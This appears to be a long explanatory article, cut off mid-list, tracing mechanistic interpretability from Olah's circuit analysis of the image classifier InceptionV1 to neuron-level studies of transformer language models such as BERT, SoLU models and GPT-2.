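# How interpretability research moved from vision networks to transformer language models

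## Image classifiers, language models and how research moved between them

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes these numbers by hand, the finished network comes without anything like source code to explain it. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the research, tries to work out what computation the numbers perform.

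From about 2018 to early 2021, a small group around the researcher Chris Olah, mostly at OpenAI, studied the inner workings of an image classifier called InceptionV1. In 2021, Olah and a largely new set of colleagues at Anthropic began the same kind of work on transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3 and the large language models that followed it. The two architectures share only some parts, so it was unclear how much of what the first group had learned would apply to language models.

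### Neurons, weights and activations

A network consists of layers, and the classic layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In InceptionV1 that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and a constant b, the neuron's output is

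a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

This output is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights once and for all, while the activations change with every new input.

Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares neural networks to ordinary software. The weights correspond to a compiled binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, a layer's activations to the program's state at some moment, and a neuron to a variable. Olah adds that sometimes a combination of neurons, rather than a single one, behaves like a variable.

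A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a combination of neurons, each with a fixed weight, such as 0.8 for the first neuron, 0.6 for the second and zero for the rest. If an input gives the first neuron an activation of 2 and the second an activation of 1, its value along that direction is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero. The distinction between neurons and directions matters because a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, may not correspond to any single neuron.

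*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, divides methods for finding out what a neuron or a direction does into those that only observe a network and those that change something in it and record the effect. The simplest change is ablation, in which a researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average value, runs the rest of the network as usual and compares the outputs. For example, a neuron may be active whenever a picture contains wheels, but this alone does not show that the network uses it to recognise cars. If the score for "car" drops when the neuron is ablated, that is much stronger evidence that it does, although setting the activation to zero may also push the later layers into a state that no real picture produces.

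### A convolutional image classifier

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It takes in a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and outputs a score for each class of object it can recognize.

The layers in between apply filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, for instance five by five, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. A filter that responds to vertical edges produces a map of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the image has a vertical edge. The next layer takes all the previous layer's channels as input and computes new ones, so its filters can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. Towards the end, the network condenses the last maps into a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

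Because the weights are the same at every position in the image, vision researchers usually treat a whole channel as one neuron. Counted this way, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 unique neurons. Distill, the online journal that published most of the work on the network, described this as a large number but one that a group effort could manage.

One of these neurons responds to cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found it in a middle-to-late layer and traced its weights back to neurons for windows and wheels in earlier layers. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position excites the car neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Windows excite the car neuron at the top of the grid, and wheels excite it at the bottom.

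In a made-up example, the weight is +0.5 for windows above and for wheels below, and −0.5 for either in the wrong place. An upright car with a window activation of 3 and a wheel activation of 4 gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, so the neuron is active. If the car is upside down, the sum is −3.5, which ReLU replaces with zero.

The example also shows why a vision network was an easy place to start. Once a researcher knows what the neurons at each end of a connection respond to, the grid of weights between them is practically a diagram of where one thing sits relative to another, whereas text has no such layout.

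### A decoder-only transformer

A GPT-type language model predicts what comes next in a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores for more probable next tokens. To write a longer text, the model adds a token to the end and repeats the process.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's structure in the form that most later work has used. An embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers, from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. The layers are arranged in a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. GPT-3 has 96 of these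 blocks. After the last block, an unembedding table converts the running sum at each position into next-token scores.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer has neurons much like those of the classic layer, and it processes each token position separately. The attention layer has no such neurons. It consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from some positions to others. The original transformer of 2017 was a translation system with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. GPT-3 and its relatives are called "decoder-only" because they have no encoder. In these models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

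A model with no blocks has only the two tables, one that turns the current token into numbers and one that turns those numbers into scores. Its prediction can therefore depend only on the current token, and the best it can do is approximate a table of which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", after which such a model can give "Obama" a high score without attention.

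If the current token is "Jane" and the text mentioned "Austen" a page earlier, many surnames could come next, and the two tables alone cannot favour the right one. An attention head can do so by directing a large share of its attention from "Jane" to the earlier "Austen", copying information from there and raising the score of "Austen" as the next token.

The main structural difference from InceptionV1 is that an attention head computes from the tokens which positions to connect, so the connections change with every text. A convolutional filter connects the same relative positions in every image, so a single weight can link a wheel in the lower part of the filter's window to a car. Attention heads have no direct equivalent of such a weight.

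### From pictures to text, 2020 to 2021

Around 2020, machine learning research was mostly about images. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research by two language researchers, cites Saphra's count of papers at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. More than three times as many of these papers referred to CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

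Interpretability research mostly meant saliency maps. A saliency map is a heat map over the picture that scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the output, usually by calculating how the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. From 2016 on, a series of papers questioned whether these maps reflected what the network computed, and some people in the field came to doubt interpretability research as a whole. Olah recalled in his 2023 talk that a longtime colleague had told him, matter-of-factly, that all of it was "bullshit".

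The term "mechanistic interpretability" came partly from that remark. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, Olah says the conversation took place shortly before he left Google Brain, and he attributes the colleague's opinion to saliency maps. He wanted a name that would make such sceptics notice that he was doing something different and give it a second look.

A saliency map shows which parts of one picture mattered to the network's answer, but leaves out the steps between the pixels and that answer. Olah wanted to know how the weights implement an algorithm, so he studied circuits, which are small subgraphs of the network made of features and the weights between them. A claim about a circuit is also easier to refute, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

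The term first appeared in public with the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran in Distill from 10 March 2020 to April 2021. *Zoom In* opened the series with three deliberately speculative claims about features, circuits and their recurrence in different networks. Eight more articles followed, on subjects such as curve detectors and the final layer of common vision models. The plan was to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and outsiders could join the project through a public chat channel.

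While the thread was running, the focus of machine learning shifted to text. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and many researchers changed fields, as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and focused it on language models.

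Olah gave his reasons in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He thought that ever larger models were coming more or less whatever anyone did, and that they differed in kind from small ones. His example was that some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly, a fault that cannot show up in a model that struggles to write a coherent sentence. He estimated that researchers without close access to the newest models would always be one to three years behind, and concluded that he should study large models at an organisation that trains them.

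This argument is about where the risks are, and it gives no particular reason to expect a method developed on InceptionV1 to work on a transformer. In the same interview, Olah acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. A group of volunteers could no longer go through such a model neuron by neuron.

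The first transformer paper, the *Mathematical Framework* of Elhage and colleagues, came out on 22 December 2021. The author lists only partly support the common description of it as the work of the Circuits group under a new employer. Of the paper's 25 authors, only Olah is among the nine people whom Distill lists as participants in the Circuits thread. Three others from that list, Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Chelsea Voss, appear in the acknowledgements. Eight of the 25 had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Olah drafted the *Mathematical Framework* and developed its foundational ideas, so the experience with InceptionV1, and the way of working that came with it, probably reached the new project largely through him.

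Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models. They began with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP layers, for two reasons. Attention heads were the part without a precedent in the earlier work, and the group had made little headway with MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. That difficulty is a little surprising, because the neurons of an MLP layer are the closest thing in a transformer to the neurons of InceptionV1, and one might have expected them to be the easy part.

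### The researchers who were already there

Computational linguists were already publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, at first on the recurrent networks that came before transformers. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, devoted to this subject, in 2018, and the main ACL conference added a track for interpretability and analysis in 2020. These researchers sometimes borrowed saliency maps from vision, but mostly they trained classifiers on a network's internal activations, studied attention patterns and looked for neurons with identifiable roles. So many of them studied one transformer, BERT, that the literature was nicknamed "BERTology".

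Among vision researchers, the word "mechanistic" marked a departure from the usual method. In language research, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, the newcomers' goals and methods continued what others had been doing for years, and the newcomers and established researchers later quarrelled over who had found what first. The *Mathematical Framework* does acknowledge the older work, referring readers to a review of Bertology and stating that most of its mathematical observations are not new.

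The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has since broadened. Elhage and colleagues first defined the term explicitly, as the attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might reverse engineer a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe now count four uses. The narrowest requires a causal account of what happens inside the network, and the broadest covers any interpretability research on AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed narrowing the term again, so that only causal and falsifiable explanations of a model would qualify. Olah wanted to set his work apart from saliency maps, but people who describe their work as mechanistic now regularly use gradient-based attribution, the technique behind those maps.

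## Circuit analysis of the image classifier InceptionV1

The approach that Olah brought to language models had taken shape on InceptionV1. In the essay that opened the Circuits thread, Olah and colleagues based it on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
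3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative, and meant them partly as statements of fact and partly as advice on how to look at networks. They cited as precedent three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth making even at the risk of such an error.

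Researchers disagreed about the first claim. Some assumed that neurons could be meaningful. Others had published evidence that image classifiers respond mostly to texture, or had argued that people misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. The dispute was hard to settle, partly because a detector for dog fur and a detector for dogs respond to nearly the same photographs.

The third claim, universality, had the weakest support, and the authors called their own evidence for it anecdotal. They thought circuits research could continue without it but would look different. If the same features appear across models, researchers can compile a catalogue of them, like a periodic table. If not, they have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these don't change every year. Universality therefore determines whether researchers moving from image classifiers to language models can apply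 any of their earlier findings or only their tools.

### Making an image that activates a neuron

The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate it most. But these dataset examples often fit several explanations. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a neuron whose top photographs all show dogs' heads. The neuron might detect heads, but one that detected snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads, would respond most to much the same photographs.

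Feature visualization produces a new image instead of searching for an existing one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the procedure. It starts from an image x of random noise, with the network's weights fixed. The researcher calculates the gradient of the neuron's activation a, which gives, for every pixel, how much a would change if that pixel changed slightly. Each pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

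x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. For most images in the article, the authors repeated this 2,560 times. Training uses gradients in a similar way, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

In this plain form, the method produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. Such images seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network give wrong answers. Researchers therefore add constraints. They can blur the image at every step, but this removes real edges along with the noise. They can also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees. Adding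 a model of what real photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the added model.

The finished image is causal evidence because the procedure added its patterns to raise the neuron's activation. For the dog-head neuron, the image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly like a head, which counts against the two rival explanations. However, the image shows only an extreme case. The neuron may respond to something else at lower activations, or to several different things, only one of which appears in the image.

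*Feature Visualization* gives an example of the second problem. The image generated for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. Generating several images together, with an added term in the objective that rewarded differences between them, produced some without eyes. This suggested that the neuron responded mainly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details. A single feature visualization is best treated as a good hypothesis to be checked against real photographs.

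### Seven arguments about curve detectors

The group's most thorough case study examined ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Curves were a sensible choice because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers already agreed networks detect, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. The group expected the study to take a week, but it took months.

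Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. The first is that feature visualization produces curves every time, even when the objective rewards variety.

The second comes from dataset examples. Photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated ones. Nick Cammarata tested this on one neuron by sorting more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and unrelated images. Nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly were curves, but strong activations are rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's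 average activation.

The group attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors. When they visualized which earlier neurons had caused the activation, they saw subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. They may well be right, but they were using the network's internals to correct labels that were meant to check the network.

The third argument relies on artificial images, which avoid this problem because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. Simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and colour and brightness made little difference. The neurons also responded weakly to straight edges and angles, which partly resemble curves. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

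For the fourth argument, joint tuning, the group rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the neuron for the next orientation became more active. Together the ten neurons cover the full circle, apart from some gaps. Other neurons, which each respond to two orientations, help fill these gaps.

The last three arguments depend on the weights. The fifth is that the weights leading into a curve detector implement a plausible way to detect curves. The sixth is that the weights leading out of it go to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which a curve detector would help to detect. For the seventh, the researchers wrote a set of weights by hand and obtained neurons that behave much like the originals.

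The neurons could still respond to some rare stimulus besides curves, as the authors concede. But this evidence makes it hard to argue that they respond to something that merely tends to accompany curves.

The arguments are not specific to curves, and the group also applied them to high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The group had not expected to find these neurons and was at first confused by them. Their discovery makes the method more convincing because it shows that the method can find more than the features anyone would guess an image classifier detects, such as curves.

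### What the weights between two curve detectors compute

A curve detector in mixed3b gets most of its input from line detectors and from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. If W(d) is the weight at offset d from the centre of the grid, and a(p + d) is the early neuron's activation at that place in the image, the early neuron contributes

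Σ W(d) · a(p + d)

to the later neuron at position p, summed over the 25 offsets.

When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The early detector responds to a short piece of curve, so these weights excite the later detector when there are small curves all along the arc, each running along the tangent of the larger one. Olah and colleagues call these small pieces "tangent curves".

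Suppose, with invented numbers, that five weights along the arc are +0.4 and the other twenty are −0.1. If the early detector has an activation of 2 at all five places on the arc, it contributes 5 × 0.4 × 2 = 4. If it has the same activation at five places in a straight column that crosses the arc once, it contributes 0.4 × 2 − 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.

An early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc, so it lowers the later neuron's activation. If the early detector is rotated only slightly, the weights are positive but larger towards the end of the arc that better matches its orientation.

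The grids in the published diagrams slightly simplify the network. In this part of InceptionV1, activations pass through a step that compresses them into fewer channels, then a ReLU, and then the five-by-five filter. The grids show the product of the two sets of weights, which leaves out the ReLU. The researchers also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the curve detectors back through the earlier layers. Edge filters combine into short lines, which combine into longer lines and small curves, which combine into the full curve detectors. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters. To test this account, Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers without copying them from InceptionV1. The handwritten neurons respond similarly to the natural ones on artificial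 curves of many radii and orientations. They work less well when colours and textures vary, so the account is more complete for geometry than for colour and texture.

This argument is probably the most persuasive of the seven, since a mistaken theory of the weights would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. However, it shows only that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm comes from reading its weights.

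### Dog heads and recurring patterns

InceptionV1 classifies objects, which are much more complex than curves. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose classes include about a hundred dog breeds, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit for dogs' heads across four layers.

The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each stage, neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference between them. The weights also depend on position, so a neuron for a head with a neck gets positive input from a head only on the correct side. At the end, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way, though some more direct connections bypass the two pathways. The researchers were surprised that training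 had produced such an orderly circuit, because detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement might have been enough.

Olah reports that the network misclassified right-facing animals when the neuron for right-facing heads and necks was removed. This test links the neuron to the behaviour its name suggests, but it does not cover the inhibition between the pathways or the step that joins them.

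The group used the term "unioning over cases" for detecting two cases separately and then combining them, and they found the same pattern elsewhere in the network. They called such recurring patterns "motifs", a word borrowed from systems biology, and suspected that motifs might in the long run matter more than individual circuits. Motifs would also be more likely to carry over to other kinds of models, since a pattern of connections can recur in a network that has never processed an image.

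Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied the motif of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a corresponding way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x).

For the curve detectors, x is the image, g is a rotation and f(x) is the list of the ten activations. Rotating the image by a tenth of a turn approximately shifts each activation to the next neuron. The weights have the same symmetry, so the grid for one orientation is a rotated copy of the grid for another. High-low frequency detectors also follow this pattern, and other neurons come in versions for different colours, sizes or left-right reflections. A researcher who understands one member of such a family largely understands the others. For the curve circuit, equivariance reduced the amount researchers had to explain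 by a factor of about 50.

The researchers then used the motif to predict that a new network, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, would develop the same families they had found in InceptionV1. The trained network's accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but it did form curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur. The design required rotated copies but did not determine what the neurons would detect. The researchers still had to match the families by eye.

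### Why this network was manageable

InceptionV1's first advantage was its small size. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, with only 1,056 in the first five layers, where the group did its most careful work. By mid-2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. The group had studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes, so the standard of understanding varied a good deal.

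Because InceptionV1 reuses each filter across the whole image, a researcher needs to study each feature only once. A neuroscientist studying vision faces tens of thousands of copies of the same feature at different positions. Olah and colleagues call this reuse one of their biggest and least discussed advantages over neuroscience.

Circuit analysis was also easier because many single neurons were meaningful. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether neurons were easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons. The group could therefore study neurons individually, except in awkward cases such as a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most features had lain along other directions, the group would have had to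 find those directions first, and the three researchers acknowledged that they had almost no idea how to do so.

Finally, interpreting a vision network is easier because people are very good at looking at pictures. Someone can glance at a feature visualization, recognise a snout and use the image as a name for the neuron. Olah compares this to giving a variable in a program a readable name.

### The objection that the work is qualitative

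Much of the evidence in circuit analysis consists of pictures that the researchers themselves selected and interpreted, and there is no agreed way to score an explanation. Olah and colleagues acknowledged the worry that such research is too qualitative to be scientific. Some machine-learning researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether the explanations helped users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, not whether its findings are true.

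"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposed judging interpretability research by the standards of natural science. Researchers can study a network much as biologists study an organism, and make claims about it that experiments could refute. The paper pointed out that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result.

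The history of cell biology shows that qualitative work can matter, but not that this work on circuits is correct. Schwann studied cells, and his third claim about them was still wrong. The reply's stronger argument is that experiments can refute a claim about a circuit. The handwritten curve detectors and the removal of the dog-head neuron were both tests that could have failed.

The objection that the examples were hand-picked is harder to answer. Olah and colleagues say they chose the detectors with the cleanest weights and the most even spacing for their diagrams of the equivariant curve circuit. That is reasonable in an explanation, but the diagrams give little idea of how tidy a typical circuit is. The group did publish an interactive catalogue of the first five layers, in which readers can pick any neuron and inspect its 50 strongest connections to the layers on either side.

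The rigour also limits scope, because a claim about a few neurons is much narrower than a claim about what the whole network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about the whole network into statements about circuits, but nobody had done this for a complete network. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to fully understand InceptionV1.

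## Reading individual neurons in language models

Researchers tried feature visualization and dataset examples on text early on and had trouble with both, although in principle the tools that worked on the curve detectors should also work on the MLP neurons of a language model.

### Generating text that activates a neuron

Feature visualization relies on changing each pixel slightly, and text does not allow such small changes. A vocabulary has no token one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers can run gradient ascent on those numbers, but the result usually does not match the embedding of any token.

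Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that such points had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they replaced each point with its nearest word, the phrases activated the neurons less than phrases found by a simple search of existing text.

They got better results by optimizing a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so that the input at each position is a weighted mixture of embeddings. Since a mixture of many words is also unlike anything the network saw in training, they used a technique called Gumbel softmax:

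p = softmax[(log q + g) / τ].

Here q is the current list of probabilities, g is random noise, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. As the researchers lower τ, almost all the probability moves to a single word.

On a small recurrent network trained on image captions, Gumbel softmax found phrases that activated neurons more strongly than those the search found. For a neuron linked to the word "race", the search found "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Gumbel softmax produced "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. The second phrase is gibberish, but it shows that the neuron also responds to motorcycles.

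A similar attempt on the transformer BERT failed, according to Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. Their own method only ever uses whole tokens. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each and uses the gradient to shortlist 512 possible replacements at each position. It then runs the model on 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced, keeps the best and repeats the process 300 times. To avoid gibberish, it maximizes

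f(t) − λ · H(t),

where f(t) is the neuron's activation on prompt t, and H(t) is the average cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the prompt's tokens a low probability. Each of the eight prompts has a different λ, so the results range from readable to strongly activating.

Thompson and colleagues applied this method to Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron responded to "for example", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which a search of 500 million tokens had not found. However, across 60 runs with different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and below about 5 the neuron responded to many unrelated prompts. The researchers could not work out what a second neuron did, even from the prompts that activated it most.

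Part of the difficulty is that the gradient poorly predicts what happens when one token replaces another. It is accurate for tiny changes, such as a slight change to a pixel, but a token can't be replaced in tiny steps. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the gradient's predictions on Gemma 2 2B, using directions found by sparse autoencoders (a later method for separating features) instead of neurons. Among the shortlisted tokens, helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top.

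One feature visualization method for text first builds prompts from tokens that the model itself considers likely, then uses gradients. It reached a higher activation than an older gradient method on 70.4% of 486 directions, and three raters, one of them an author, found its prompts easier to interpret. Adding a penalty for unreadable text to the older method did not clearly change the ratings. Feature visualization now works on text to some extent, but researchers had to redesign the search, and most still look for examples in a dataset.

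### One BERT neuron on several datasets

Dataset examples work on text without any such redesign. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) first found the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Viewed alone, each set would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, different from the other two.

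To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. Annotators then read sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, others contained the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random.

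Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the dataset. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations, so each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Some directions had a more general meaning, though. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairings of a word and a neuron showed the word's frequency rising or falling steadily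 as the neuron's activation increased, but only 1.9% did so in all four datasets.

Single neurons in InceptionV1 had been interpretable more often than random directions, but this study found no such difference in BERT. However, the "neurons" it examined are coordinates of the final layer's output. No non-linear function acts on them one at a time, as ReLU does on the neurons of InceptionV1, so there was little reason to expect them to be more interpretable than other directions. The study does not settle whether the neurons inside MLP layers are equally misleading. Its advice to check every interpretation on several datasets applies to both kinds of neuron. These checks matter more for text than for images, because vision researchers could also compare dataset examples with generated images.

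### Changing the network to make its neurons readable

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues admitted to "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far" and called this a major weakness of their work. Six months later, many of the same researchers tried changing the network itself. They suspected that its neurons were hard to read because most of them responded to several unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), they replaced the function that MLP neurons normally apply with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

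SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and each input is multiplied by its own share. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that uses a single neuron keeps its strength, and one spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore favour features that have a neuron to themselves.

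On its own, this change made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers restored the lost performance by following it with layer normalization, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size.

Some of the authors then judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with the new function and five without, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without the new function and about 60% with it. The difference was much smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, where 33% were interpretable without the function and 42% with it.

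The added normalization probably undid some of SoLU's suppression of features. SoLU makes a feature spread over many neurons very small, but the rescaling can make it large again. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after normalization than before it. This check was informal and not blind, but its result fits the researchers' suspicion that they had made some features easier to read by hiding others.

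They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. Top examples show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active, which turned out to be a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour. The 60% is therefore better understood as the share of neurons whose strongest activations have a recognizable theme.

The new models gave the group a first idea of what MLP neurons do at different depths. Early neurons often put words back together from their tokens, such as "Trend" and "ing", or recognize a token in one language. Three separate neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. One neuron in the middle layers was active on numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons often split words up again, like one that was active on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues compare the neurons that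 recognize a token in one language to the families of rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1. The comparison is tentative, but it shows that researchers drew on the earlier vision work for ideas of what to look for.

Elhage and colleagues also found neurons for famous people and geographic regions, similar to neurons already known from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) had described the CLIP neurons, which are in the part of the model that processes images. Each responds to one subject in several forms, such as photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name. Elhage and colleagues suggest that training CLIP to match images to text encouraged it to represent the kinds of things that language models represent.

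CLIP's neurons can represent abstract subjects, but feature visualization still works on them because CLIP's image input consists of pixels. Abstract concepts were therefore probably a smaller obstacle in language models than the discrete input and the mixing of features within neurons.

### Automated descriptions of neurons

GPT-3 has millions of neurons, too many for people to study one at a time. Vision researchers had already begun to automate the work. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that produces a short description of each neuron in an image network. Its training data, as *DeViL* (2023) explains, consisted of more than 50,000 descriptions by people who saw the 15 images that most activated a neuron, masked to show only the regions where it was active. For a set of images E, MILAN picks the description d with the highest value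 of

log p(d | E) − log p(d).

The second term penalizes descriptions that are common for any neuron. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.2 given the images and 0.1 in general, while "dog's snout" has a probability of 0.1 given the images and 0.001 in general. The images make "animal" twice as probable and "dog's snout" a hundred times as probable, so MILAN picks "dog's snout". *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's need for hand-written descriptions limits its use beyond its own dataset.

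A large language model can write descriptions without such a dataset. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the older GPT-2. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had sorted images by hand for the study of curve detectors. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
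2. GPT-4 receives only this explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
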